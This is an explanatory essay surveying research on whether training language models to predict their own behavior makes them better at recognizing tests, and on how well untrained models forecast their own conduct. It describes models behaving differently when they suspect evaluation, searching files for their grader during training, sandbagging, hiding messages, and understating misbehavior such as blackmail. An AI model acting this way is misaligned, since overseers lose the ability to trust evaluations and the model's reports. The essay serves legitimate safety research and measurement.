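The argument has four steps. First, self-prediction questions look like test items, so a model that sees thousands of them may get better at spotting such items. Second, the training teaches the model that someone records its behavior and compares it with its predictions. Third, the model can use what it knows about its own tendencies to infer how its developers assess it. Fourth, a model that can tell tests from ordinary use could behave well only in tests and predict that it will behave well, so its predictions would always match its measured behavior.

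Besides an ability, the last step requires the model to have some tendency to act on what it recognizes, and a fixed answer key doesn't reward it for doing so.

### Whether the questions look like tests

The self-prediction questions look like tests. Binder and colleagues took some of their prompts from MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice exams that developers commonly use to compare models. Blandfort and Pawar's yes-or-no items each probe a particular behavior. In both cases, the question about the model's behavior is added to an item that already looks like part of an exam.

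Models can detect signs that they are being evaluated. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, which covers a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, lists formatting and synthetic web pages among the cues that models mentioned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also named particular benchmarks. Sometimes the researchers' control question was enough to reveal the test to a model. A question about how the model would behave could plausibly do the same.

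But recognizing an exam question is different from knowing whether someone is running a test, since students also paste exam questions into chatbots. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined this difference in open-weight models. First, 37 models sorted transcripts into evaluation and deployment. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, below the human baseline of 0.819.

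The next test used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark items and some test items looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, because it had been classifying prompts by format.

Self-prediction training could easily make a model better at detecting exam-like formats. It gives the model many exam-like items but no examples labelled "test" or "real user", so it doesn't directly teach the model to distinguish a benchmark question from the same question in a student's homework. A model that reacts only to format would still distort benchmark results, because most benchmarks have an exam-like format.

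The hypothetical wording of the questions may matter too. Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 tasks, each presented once as a real situation and once as a hypothetical one. Under the hypothetical wording, clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, and signs of evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning rose from 1.7% to 3.9%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, and the overall rate of compliance hardly changed. The experiment tested one small model and changed the wording of prompts without training on them, but it suggests that a model may treat a hypothetical request as a different situation from a real one.

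### Whether the answers reveal that someone keeps a record

Some of the example prompts in Binder and colleagues' appendix begin with "Previously, you were asked the following question" and then ask about the response "you gave". A model could infer from this wording that its response was recorded. The labels are short answers such as "true" or "h", which contain no information about who recorded the response, why, or how a test differs from ordinary use.

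Training a model on text that explicitly explains evaluations can change its test results. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) finetuned models from three families on about 106 million tokens of synthetic documents describing seven traits of evaluations. The trained models then scored better on safety benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that this happened without the models stating that they recognized a test.

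This is the published experiment closest to the feared side effect, and it makes the worry more credible because knowledge picked up in finetuning changed the scores without any visible sign. But the finetuning documents explained how evaluations work, and self-prediction examples don't. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model could learn the same thing from thousands of one-word answers.

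The type of training probably matters. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about his work testing models at Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn describes a model that, late in a reinforcement learning run, reasoned in writing about what the dataset rewards and regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. Reasoning about the grader can raise a model's reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. In Binder's recipe, the model learns a fixed answer and cannot reason before giving it, so training has no such reasoning to strengthen. A developer who rewards self-predictions through reinforcement learning and lets the model reason first has more reason to worry that it will learn to recognize evaluations.

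### Whether self-knowledge helps a model guess how developers test it

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might infer facts about its evaluation and deployment from the limits of what it knows. For example, a model that knows roughly when its knowledge ends could notice that the date in a prompt doesn't fit.

Wrong beliefs about itself can also make a model suspicious of a test. Hobbhahn describes a test built around a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model rejected the premise that a system called o4 or o5 existed, because it believed the next model had to be GPT-5. His team had to change the whole scenario before the model treated it as plausible. A model with more accurate beliefs about itself might have been less suspicious, so better self-knowledge doesn't always make tests easier to detect.

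Current self-prediction training also teaches a skill far from what a model would need to guess how developers run their tests. That would take several steps of reasoning from general facts about its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found that learning to predict single answers barely helps a model report even the rates of its own behaviors, and that the gains from training on rates don't spread widely across behaviors either.

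Models may also gain some self-knowledge without self-prediction training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 ordinary questions with words drawn at random from a list of 50. When then asked "What will my first word likely be?", the model tended to give the word it had learned, although its training had included no questions of that kind. The experimenters restricted its answers to the 50 words, so the model may simply have produced the trained word whenever the original question appeared in the prompt. Still, if self-knowledge helps a model detect tests, a developer can't remove the risk just by leaving self-prediction questions out of training.

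### What the tests of GPT-4o found

Binder and colleagues checked whether their training had increased GPT-4o's situational awareness. They compared the trained model with the original and with a control, a GPT-4o finetuned on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt. The control could learn the tasks from these examples without self-knowledge. They tested all three models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, with and without an added prompt describing the model's situation.

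| Score | Original GPT-4o | Control | Trained on self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Whole dataset, with situating prompt | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Predict Tokens task | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Predict Tokens task, with situating prompt | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The overall score rose no more than the control's. The clear gain was on Predict Tokens, which closely resembles the training, and the researchers saw no consistent improvement on the other tasks.

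Binder and colleagues also tested for possibly dangerous abilities, using OpenAI's public collection of evaluations. The self-prediction model did worse than the control at *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Another evaluation tested whether copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. Copies that could do this might give different questioners the same false account and so defeat checks that compare their answers. The score rose from −0.05 to 0, which the researchers still consider low. At hiding messages in text, the self-prediction model scored 1 percentage point higher than the control across 4,000 samples. The researchers don't consider this meaningful, since two finetuning runs can differ by that much for other reasons.

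These results are reassuring about that training run on that model. They are much weaker evidence about evaluation awareness, because the published tables give no separate score for telling evaluation from deployment. If the dataset score averages many tasks, the score on one task could rise by several points and barely change the average. Even a separate score would have been shaky evidence. When Nayan and colleagues replaced the prompts in the same dataset's questions about developer oversight with neutral paraphrases, accuracy fell significantly for 13 of 36 models, by amounts unrelated to whether anyone was overseeing the models.

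The dataset also measures only what a model can work out when asked, not whether it notices a test on its own or behaves differently when it does. GPT-4o dates from 2024, before models routinely wrote long chains of reasoning. A newer model may have more use for a small amount of self-knowledge because it can combine that knowledge with other clues.

### Other training that has raised evaluation awareness

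Several kinds of training have made models more aware of tests without asking them to predict themselves. Hobbhahn reports results from a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. During one reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities, the share of cases in which the model showed evaluation awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. Training meant to make OpenAI's o3 model safer at least doubled its evaluation awareness.

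Hobbhahn's understanding is that evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from alignment finetuning, though he asked a colleague in the audience to correct him if that was wrong. His team removed the examples that mentioned evaluations before one stage of its safety training, and awareness rose anyway. He concludes that developers should expect this from any modern reinforcement learning. The filtering result also means that deleting every mention of a test from self-prediction training data may not be enough to prevent evaluation awareness.

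Open models allow a cleaner comparison because outsiders can examine them at every stage. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compare two versions of a model that differ only by about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version stated about twice as often that it was in an evaluation.

Supervised finetuning, the method behind most self-prediction training, can also affect evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues scored statements of evaluation awareness on a scale from 0 to 3 at four stages of Olmo 3's training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 0.9% of outputs scored above zero before finetuning, 3.4% after it, and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. That finetuning turned a program that continues text into a chat assistant, a much larger change than teaching an assistant to answer one more type of question.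 Nayan and colleagues found that the same kind of change improved test detection by 0.05 to 0.17 in AUROC within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, don't show a steady trend in evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 states its evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that model's card, notes a higher rate for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7, but another of Anthropic's tests suggested the opposite.

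How often a model mentions a test is a poor guide to how often it recognizes one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

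### Whether recognizing a test changes what a model does

The most direct evidence comes from editing a model's reasoning. In the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, as Hobbhahn describes it, the experimenters removed passages that mentioned an evaluation from the model's reasoning and let it continue. The model then acted covertly more often. It did so less often when they inserted such passages, taken from its own reasoning in other transcripts, into reasoning that had none. Neither edit fully produced or eliminated the behavior. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may weigh several considerations, or that deleting the visible words leaves some of the recognition in place.

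Hobbhahn also cites an experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, some of which represented fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned evaluations less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if suspicion of a test had been making it behave better. But a model also needs to notice suspicious content to refuse a real criminal, so suppressing those features could make it behave worse for a reason unrelated to tests. Hobbhahn says that questions about causation remain.

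Other results are weaker. Heidari and colleagues review the literature and call it mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being evaluated had only a limited effect on open reasoning models' benchmark answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised the refusal rate of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on one safety benchmark. Anthropic describes hints of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 and a tendency to reason about grading, with apparently only modest effects on behavior.

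Such effects are easy to misread, as an experiment by Nayan and colleagues shows. They gave 35 models harmful requests under different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt instead described the situation as real. If the models had been behaving well only for tests, describing the situation as real should have raised compliance. A simpler explanation is that both additions made the models more careful.

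Recognizing a test and behaving differently because of it also seem to be largely separate traits. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of awareness, framing effects and internal signals across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. So even if self-prediction training made a model better at recognizing tests, we couldn't infer that its behavior would change. A model's behavior on tests could also change without its outputs mentioning tests any more often, as happened after training on documents about evaluation design.

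A model's awareness of being evaluated can make a test unusable before anyone knows how much that awareness affects its behavior. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

### When the labels describe conduct in tests

Self-prediction training can give misleading results even if it doesn't affect evaluation awareness, because the labels may already describe how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

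In the business example, the model approved 60% of the plans when the developer recorded its behavior. Suppose the developer wrote those plans, and the model recognized 40% of them as tests. It approved 30% of the ones it recognized and 80% of the rest. The recorded rate is then

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60.

If the model never mistakes a real user for a tester, it approves 80% of real users' plans. Training teaches it to predict 60%, which is 20 points too low. In general, if the model recognizes a share s of the prompts as tests, and approves plans at rate b_T on those prompts and b_D on the others, the label is s(b_D − b_T) below its approval rate for real users.

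Before training, this model predicted 80%. That prediction seemed wrong when compared with the developer's record, but it was exactly right about real users, and training replaced it with a false one. This can happen without deception, because the model may be more careful with material that looks like an exam.

Measuring the behavior again after training doesn't reveal the error if the developer reuses the prompts. The model still recognizes them as evaluations and approves 60% again, so its prediction looks perfect.

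The share s is probably not negligible for common benchmarks. Donnelly and colleagues examined the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model without any special training, and found that it remarked on a test question in 34.5% of MMLU prompts, compared with 7.5% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model never went on to say in the MMLU cases that someone was evaluating *it*, so it may only have recognized an exam question. The size of the error depends on whether the model answers differently when it makes such a remark. The difference is probably small for a question about photosynthesis, but it could be large for a question about whether the model wants more influence.

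### How to measure the effect

Nobody seems to have published measurements of evaluation awareness before and after self-prediction training. The experiment would be fairly simple because most of the parts already exist.

An experiment to test this needs the original model, a copy trained on self-prediction, and at least two controls of the same size. One could be the control described earlier, trained on the same prompts without any self-prediction questions. The other could be trained on the self-prediction questions with answers taken from a different model, as in Binder and colleagues' comparison of two models. If both the self-prediction copy and this second control get better at recognizing tests, the cause is the form of the questions. If only the self-prediction copy improves, the cause is more likely what it learned about itself.

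The prompts should include both test items and real requests from users who have agreed to their use, and each group should contain both exam-like and casual wording. Public chat logs are an imperfect substitute for real requests because, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, many conversations in WildChat look like attempts to break a model's safeguards, which makes them resemble tests.

After each reply, the experimenter could ask the model whether the conversation was an evaluation, and could also count how often the model says it is being evaluated without being asked. Those counts depend heavily on the scoring. Heidari and colleagues had another model judge the outputs of the finetuned Olmo models twice. About 3% to 6% of outputs scored above zero on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 57% to 67% on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter therefore has to use the same scoring before and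 after training, and for the controls.

The experimenter would also have to run each trained copy on both groups of prompts and compare its behavior. Suppose the self-prediction copy gives harmful advice in 12% of real conversations and 6% of tests, a gap of 6 points, while the control gives it in 11% and 8%, a gap of 3. The self-prediction content would then account for 3 extra points. With 1,000 independent replies for each of the four rates, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, so the result could be chance. With 4,000 replies for each, it is about 0.9 points. The experimenter would also need several training runs with different random seeds, because separate runs vary by more than sampling error alone.

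The same data would settle the labelling problem for that model, since the experimenter could grade its predictions separately against its behavior in tests and with real users. If the predictions fit only the tests, the labels need to come from real use. If they fit both but the model now recognizes tests more often, the predictions are still accurate, but the developer has reason to repeat the comparison after any further training. A developer who asks a model without self-prediction training about its behavior avoids the risk that such training teaches it to recognize tests, but still has to check its answers against its behavior outside tests.

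## Asking an untrained model compared with training it to answer

A developer can also use *elicitation*, which means drawing out an ability a model already has by choosing the prompt or the form of the question, without changing the model's weights. Elicitation avoids the side effects of self-prediction training, but it is useful only if the untrained model can already predict some of its own behavior.

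The case for training starts from doubt that an untrained model can reliably describe its own behavior. Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI systems, so a model can give a plausible account of how an AI assistant behaves without using any information about itself. Binder and colleagues note that current models often make false claims about themselves for this reason. Blandfort and Pawar add that ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

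Questions with checkable answers could provide that reward. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, are interested in questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model is suffering or has preferences about how people treat it. They believe training could produce accurate, introspective answers to these too, although they call their methods preliminary.

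The argument for asking a model without training it first is that its weights stay the same, so its answers come from the same model that users talk to. Training can change a model's behavior in unintended ways, and Perez and Long worry that introspective training might create the states it is meant to detect. If a model starts to report preferences about its treatment after such training, a developer can't easily tell whether the training revealed those preferences or produced them.

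### What untrained models can predict

Blandfort and Pawar found the correlation of +0.04 mentioned earlier when they gave untrained models only a description of the situation. They also ran tests with more information. In one, they gave a model its own measured rates in other situations. In another, they gave it the exact test items, had it estimate the chance that it would act a certain way on each one, and averaged its estimates.

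The average correlation between predicted and measured behavior was 0.19 with the model's own record and 0.24 with the exact items. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in a model's behavior. With the exact items, the typical model reached only 27% of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measured rates.

The same models did at least as well when the question wasn't about them. On the exact items, they scored +0.28 when asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do and +0.24 when asked about themselves, a difference within the margin of error. Each model's predictions also fit other models' behavior almost as well (+0.25) as its own (+0.27).

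A low score means little if there is nothing specific to know about a model. If all models find the same school subjects hard, a model can predict its own results from general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in each evaluation was specific to a model. If r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise allows, the specific share is

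1 − (r / c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The estimated share was about 4% for factual knowledge, but about 97% for an evaluation in which the model plays an airline's customer-service agent and a customer pushes it to break company policy. Even with so much model-specific variation to predict in the airline evaluation, the models scored only +0.01 from a description and +0.11 with the opening of each conversation. This result is tentative because each model had only seven situations to rank and had to forecast a long conversation from its start.

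More capable models did not clearly do better. The study covers nine models in twelve entries, because the three largest (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) appear with and without reasoning. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the larger models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with size is still possible. The study doesn't include the strongest models released since.

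### How naming the model changes the answer

Asking a model about itself made its predictions more flattering but no more accurate. On the six evaluations that measured harmful conduct, models given only a description of the evaluation put their own rate an average of 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the test of factual knowledge, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they put their own rate 7 points higher, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves.

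One reason is that models tend to answer "would you" questions by stating a policy. A model asked whether it would cave in to a user who pushes back tends to say no, but it gives an estimate when asked how often a typical assistant would. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general.

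A clearer description of the test made the denials stronger. In one evaluation, a model takes an exam in which a wrong answer earns the most points. Given a vague description, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose that answer 75% of the time. When the description made clear that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%.

The generic question sometimes produces less accurate estimates, though. In the exam test, models' estimates for themselves were 2 points too low on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but the average size of the error, in either direction, rose slightly from 25 points to 27.

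### A benchmark with the opposite result

*Me, Myself, and π*, published in March 2026, reached a different conclusion. It introduced Introspect-Bench, which has 796 test cases for untrained models across four tasks, and reported that models predict their own behavior better than other models do (p = 0.021).

In the first, a model predicts a particular word of its own reply, such as the third, without writing the reply. Most prompts ask for creative writing, which has no correct answer a model could have memorized. Scores ranged from 38% to 60%.

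The second task uses 196 ethical dilemmas with two options. The experimenters let the model reason in writing ten times and average the probabilities it gives to each option. In a separate prompt, the model has to predict the outcome of that reasoning without doing it. In the third task, the model reads a text it wrote and picks the prompt that produced it from several paraphrases. In the fourth, the model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

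Only the first two tasks ask a model to predict what it will do. Nearly all models scored above 90% on the guessing game, which mainly shows that they write clear clues. The paraphrase results are hard to judge because the main text describes five candidate prompts and the appendix shows three. Several models scored below 40%, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time with five candidates and 33% with three.

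In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's prediction was much closer to its reasoned answer than its answer was when it was told to decide at once. The paper concludes that the model can access its later decision without reasoning through the dilemma.

Asking a model to predict the result of careful reasoning may improve its score simply by making it hedge. The score is a measure of distance, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which heavily penalizes confident misses. Suppose a model's reasoning ends with a 60% probability for option A, while its immediate answer gives A 95%. The divergence is 0.56. If the model instead predicts 70%, the divergence falls to 0.02, but a model that knows nothing about itself and always predicts 50% also scores 0.02. To rule out hedging as the explanation, the experimenters could ask the model what a careful AI assistant would conclude, or compare its predictions with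 a constant 50%.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies measure different abilities. The word task is single-prompt prediction, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations.

Their data suggest how a model can have an advantage in predicting itself on single items without much self-knowledge. When they showed a model exact knowledge questions and asked how another, named model would do, its predictions fit its own results better (+0.28) than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question apparently started the model on answering it, which affected its prediction about any model. Such a model would predict its own results better than its peers could, even though it would make the same kind of prediction about any other model.

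The controls differ too. Introspect-Bench keeps the target the same and changes which model predicts it. It has no version of its questions that covers AI agents in general, so it can't separate a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of AI models. The task prompts in its appendix also address the model as "you" and never name another model. If the other models received those prompts unchanged, they were predicting their own replies, and would naturally do worse at matching another model's. Binder and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because they first trained the second model on thousands of examples of the first model's behavior.

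Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with other models also has a weakness. The average of other models' predictions about themselves fit a model's behavior better than its own prediction did (+0.35 versus +0.24). But averaging cancels some of the errors in the predictions, so part of that lead would exist even if each of the other models' predictions were no more accurate than the model's own. The similar values of +0.27 and +0.25 are better evidence, because that comparison uses one model's predictions at a time.

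Both results can therefore be true. An untrained model may have a small advantage in predicting its next few words, while its account of how often it flatters users or breaks rules mostly describes AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar's finding is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how a model behaves, and it is better supported. They wrote down their main claims before scoring the final test set, and nine of the thirteen held exactly as stated.

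### What training adds

Training clearly improves single-prompt prediction. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the Llama experiment described earlier on three other open-weight models. They also checked whether the trained models had become better at predicting their general tendencies when given the exact items, as well as when given only a description.

| Model | Single-prompt accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Correlation from a description | Correlation with the exact items |
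|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

All four models improved on single prompts, by 9 to 36 percentage points. The changes in the last two columns are small, and some are increases while others are decreases. These correlations come from fewer evaluations than the averages given earlier, so the starting values differ.

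The table also shows that some untrained models can already predict single replies. Before training, DeepSeek was right 62.2% of the time, which is 24 points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. This was close to Gemma's score after training. Qwen started below that baseline and gained the most. In some models, training may therefore have brought out an ability that other models already showed when asked.

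Training on rates generalized no more broadly. It taught models to predict their yes-bias in new categories of questions, but their direct self-reports on the other evaluations rose by only 0.00 to 0.04 on average. Results on individual evaluations were erratic. On PropensityBench, which tests whether a model under pressure will use a forbidden tool, Llama's self-reports from a description improved from 0.00 to +0.35, while its predictions when shown the exact items fell from +0.51 to −0.13.

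### Why gains might stay at one level

Blandfort and Pawar call this pattern *grain-locking*, because training at one level of detail seems to improve predictions only at that level. They explain it with the hypothesis that a model can learn to read off a property of its next reply, but can only memorize a separate rate for each kind of question. Rates memorized for questions about wanting influence would not help with questions about demographic bias.

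They propose several tests but have not run them. One is to show a model all the items of a kind together and ask for the overall rate. If the difficulty is in combining many cases, this should work worse than asking about each item and averaging the answers, although the information is the same. Another is to let the model write its reply first and then turn that reply into a prediction. If this works much better than asking directly, the model can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.

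Some of Blandfort and Pawar's own results fit the hypothesis poorly. Predicting behavior item by item and averaging the predictions looks like repeated single-prompt prediction, so a model trained on single prompts should have improved at it. But Llama gained only 0.05, and two of the four models got worse. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have difficulty allowing for chance variation between replies, but differences between the tasks could also explain these results. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, a model has to predict how it will react to a second message from the user, but its training covered only properties of its next reply.

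After training on rates, Gemma's average score with the exact items rose from +0.20 to +0.48, while Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek all got slightly worse. The paper's text describes Gemma's gain as confined to PropensityBench, where the score rose from +0.12 to +0.72, but its table shows increases on all four evaluations, including from +0.28 to +0.42 for sycophancy. One exception among four models doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it suggests that the boundary between levels is not strict.

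### Training on the effects of prompt edits

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the models' own behavior, and found wider transfer.

The training data came from an automated procedure called CHIVE, which first runs a model several times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, the investigator, reads the replies and looks for unexpected behavior. It then edits the prompt in several ways, reruns the first model on each version and records how often the behavior occurs.

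In one case, an investigator asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. Gemma had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

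Each edit then becomes a yes-or-no question. The model receives the original conversation and a claim that the edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues used only clear cases, labelling a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Half the claims were true. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000, using low-rank adapters.

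The researchers tested the models on hints, which the training data did not target. Some test prompts were multiple-choice questions with a hint such as a professor's opinion about the answer. Others were Reddit posts about a personal conflict, followed by the user's view of who was in the wrong. The model had to say whether its answer would have been different without the hint. Each test had 150 cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer and 150 in which it had made little difference, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For comparison, the researchers gave the same conversations and questions to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model without this training.

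The accuracies below follow from the error rates that the study reports.

| Model and test | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit posts | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit posts | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Training helped in all four cases, but unevenly. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said that the cue mattered, so some of its gain came from learning to say no. The larger model too often said that the cue didn't matter, and even after training it recognized only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer about a Reddit post. In the multiple-choice test, a cue that made no difference was more likely to point to the correct option, so a model that can work out the right answer has an advantage.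 This probably helped Claude.

The trained models also did well on new claims from CHIVE, including claims based on simulated safety tests instead of ordinary conversations. Their AUROC in telling true claims from false ones was within 0.03 of Claude's on every set. Training the models to write explanations of their behavior worked less well. On held-out cases, these explanations helped weak models predict the trained model's behavior but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

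### Whether the prompt-edit results contradict grain-locking

The hint results count against one part of the grain-locking account. Blandfort and Pawar found that even at the same level of detail, training only helped on the kinds of question in the training data. But the skill Karvonen and colleagues' models learned from coding mistakes and odd story endings carried over to hints in exam questions. The difference is plausibly due to the variety of the training data, since the rate training used one format and one bias, while CHIVE covered thousands of different behaviors.

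Both the training claims and the hint tests concern the effect of one change to one conversation. Neither requires the model to say how often hints sway it overall, so the results do not show transfer from single prompts to general tendencies.

These results also don't show that the models learned about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, in a study that used only hints. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or a model may need more data to show it on tasks this varied, because it first has to learn what behavior to expect in general.

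The study shows that skill at self-prediction can transfer, but it provides little evidence about the side effects of training for it. Its training labels describe each model before training, and it does not report how the main models' behavior changed. It measured the change only for a version of Qwen3-8B trained with a penalty on drift. That version's behavior stayed close to the original's, and it predicted no better than the version trained without the penalty.

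### Getting better answers without training

An untrained model's answers depend on the form of the question. Blandfort and Pawar compared several forms on the same evaluations.

| Method | Information provided | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its own rate | Description | +0.04 |
| Ask for the rate of AI agents in general | Description | +0.16 |
| Ask in which of two situations it is more likely to act | Two descriptions | +0.22 |
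| Show the model its record and ask for its own rate | Measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| Show the same record to another model | Measured rates in other situations | +0.28 |
| Ask the model for its own rate | Exact items | +0.24 |
| Ask for the rate of AI agents in general | Exact items | +0.28 |

In a *forced choice*, the model reads two situations and picks the one in which it is more likely to act a certain way. Many such choices give a ranking. For example, the model that reviews business plans could pick whether it is more likely to approve a plan for a restaurant or one for a software company. It can answer without stating that it approves bad plans, which may be why forced choice works better than a direct question. On PropensityBench, every model answered that it would never use a forbidden tool, so direct self-report scored zero, while forced choice scored +0.21.

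A ranking doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. The business model could give the same answer whether it approves 10% of restaurant plans and 5% of software plans, or 90% and 85%. Showing the exact items didn't improve forced choice, which stayed at +0.22. The results include no forced-choice questions about AI agents in general, so the gain over a direct question may have nothing to do with self-knowledge.

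Showing a model its own record raised the score from +0.04 to +0.19, but the gain came from the information in the record. Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from the same records. When the six smaller models each read all six records, they did no better with their own (+0.24) than with another model's (+0.25). A developer who has such a record should therefore give it to whichever model forecasts best. The method needs measurements from similar situations, so it can't help predict a kind of behavior that nobody has measured.

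Asking about AI agents in general requires no measurements and avoids much of the flattering bias, but how well it works depends on the wording. In a check on six smaller models, describing the situation in the third person lowered the generic question's score from +0.19 to +0.06. Asking about the model itself then did just as well as the generic question.

Tricks for getting past a model's reluctance mostly failed. In a *list experiment*, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing answers to lists with and without the sensitive item shows how common that item is without anyone having to admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar used roughly half of their prediction-question budget on this method, and it scored 0.00. Casual slang and an assurance that models do this all the time raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on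 PropensityBench to +0.47, but the combination didn't work for other models.

The researchers also tested observing the model instead of asking it. They had a second model invent situations that matched each description, then ran the first model on them. This scored only +0.14 on average, but it was the best method (+0.56) for a set of scenarios in which models may blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Direct questions scored +0.19 on those scenarios, and the models greatly understated how often they would misbehave.

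None of these methods predicted a model's behavior as well as the average measured behavior of other models, which scored +0.53 and doesn't require asking the model anything. That average doesn't help where models differ widely, and it scored −0.09 on the airline test.

### Which purposes favor which approach

For a safety check on a model that people already use, asking the model as it is works better than training it to answer. Training would produce a different model, and the skill it teaches might not cover the behavior in question. The developer can describe the exact situation in the prompt, ask what the model itself and AI agents in general would do, and use the answers to decide what to test first. A denial is weak evidence, since models also denied behavior that they often showed.

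Training is more useful when a developer needs many predictions about single replies, such as whether a user's opinion swayed an answer. It improves these predictions a lot, and the gains can extend to new settings if the training data is varied. But if a second model learns the task equally well, as in the prompt-edit study, the developer can train that model and leave the first one as it is. Asking an untrained model can also be cheaper, since a few elicitation prompts cost almost nothing, whereas Karvonen and colleagues spent about $26,000 on Claude to investigate the smaller model's behavior.

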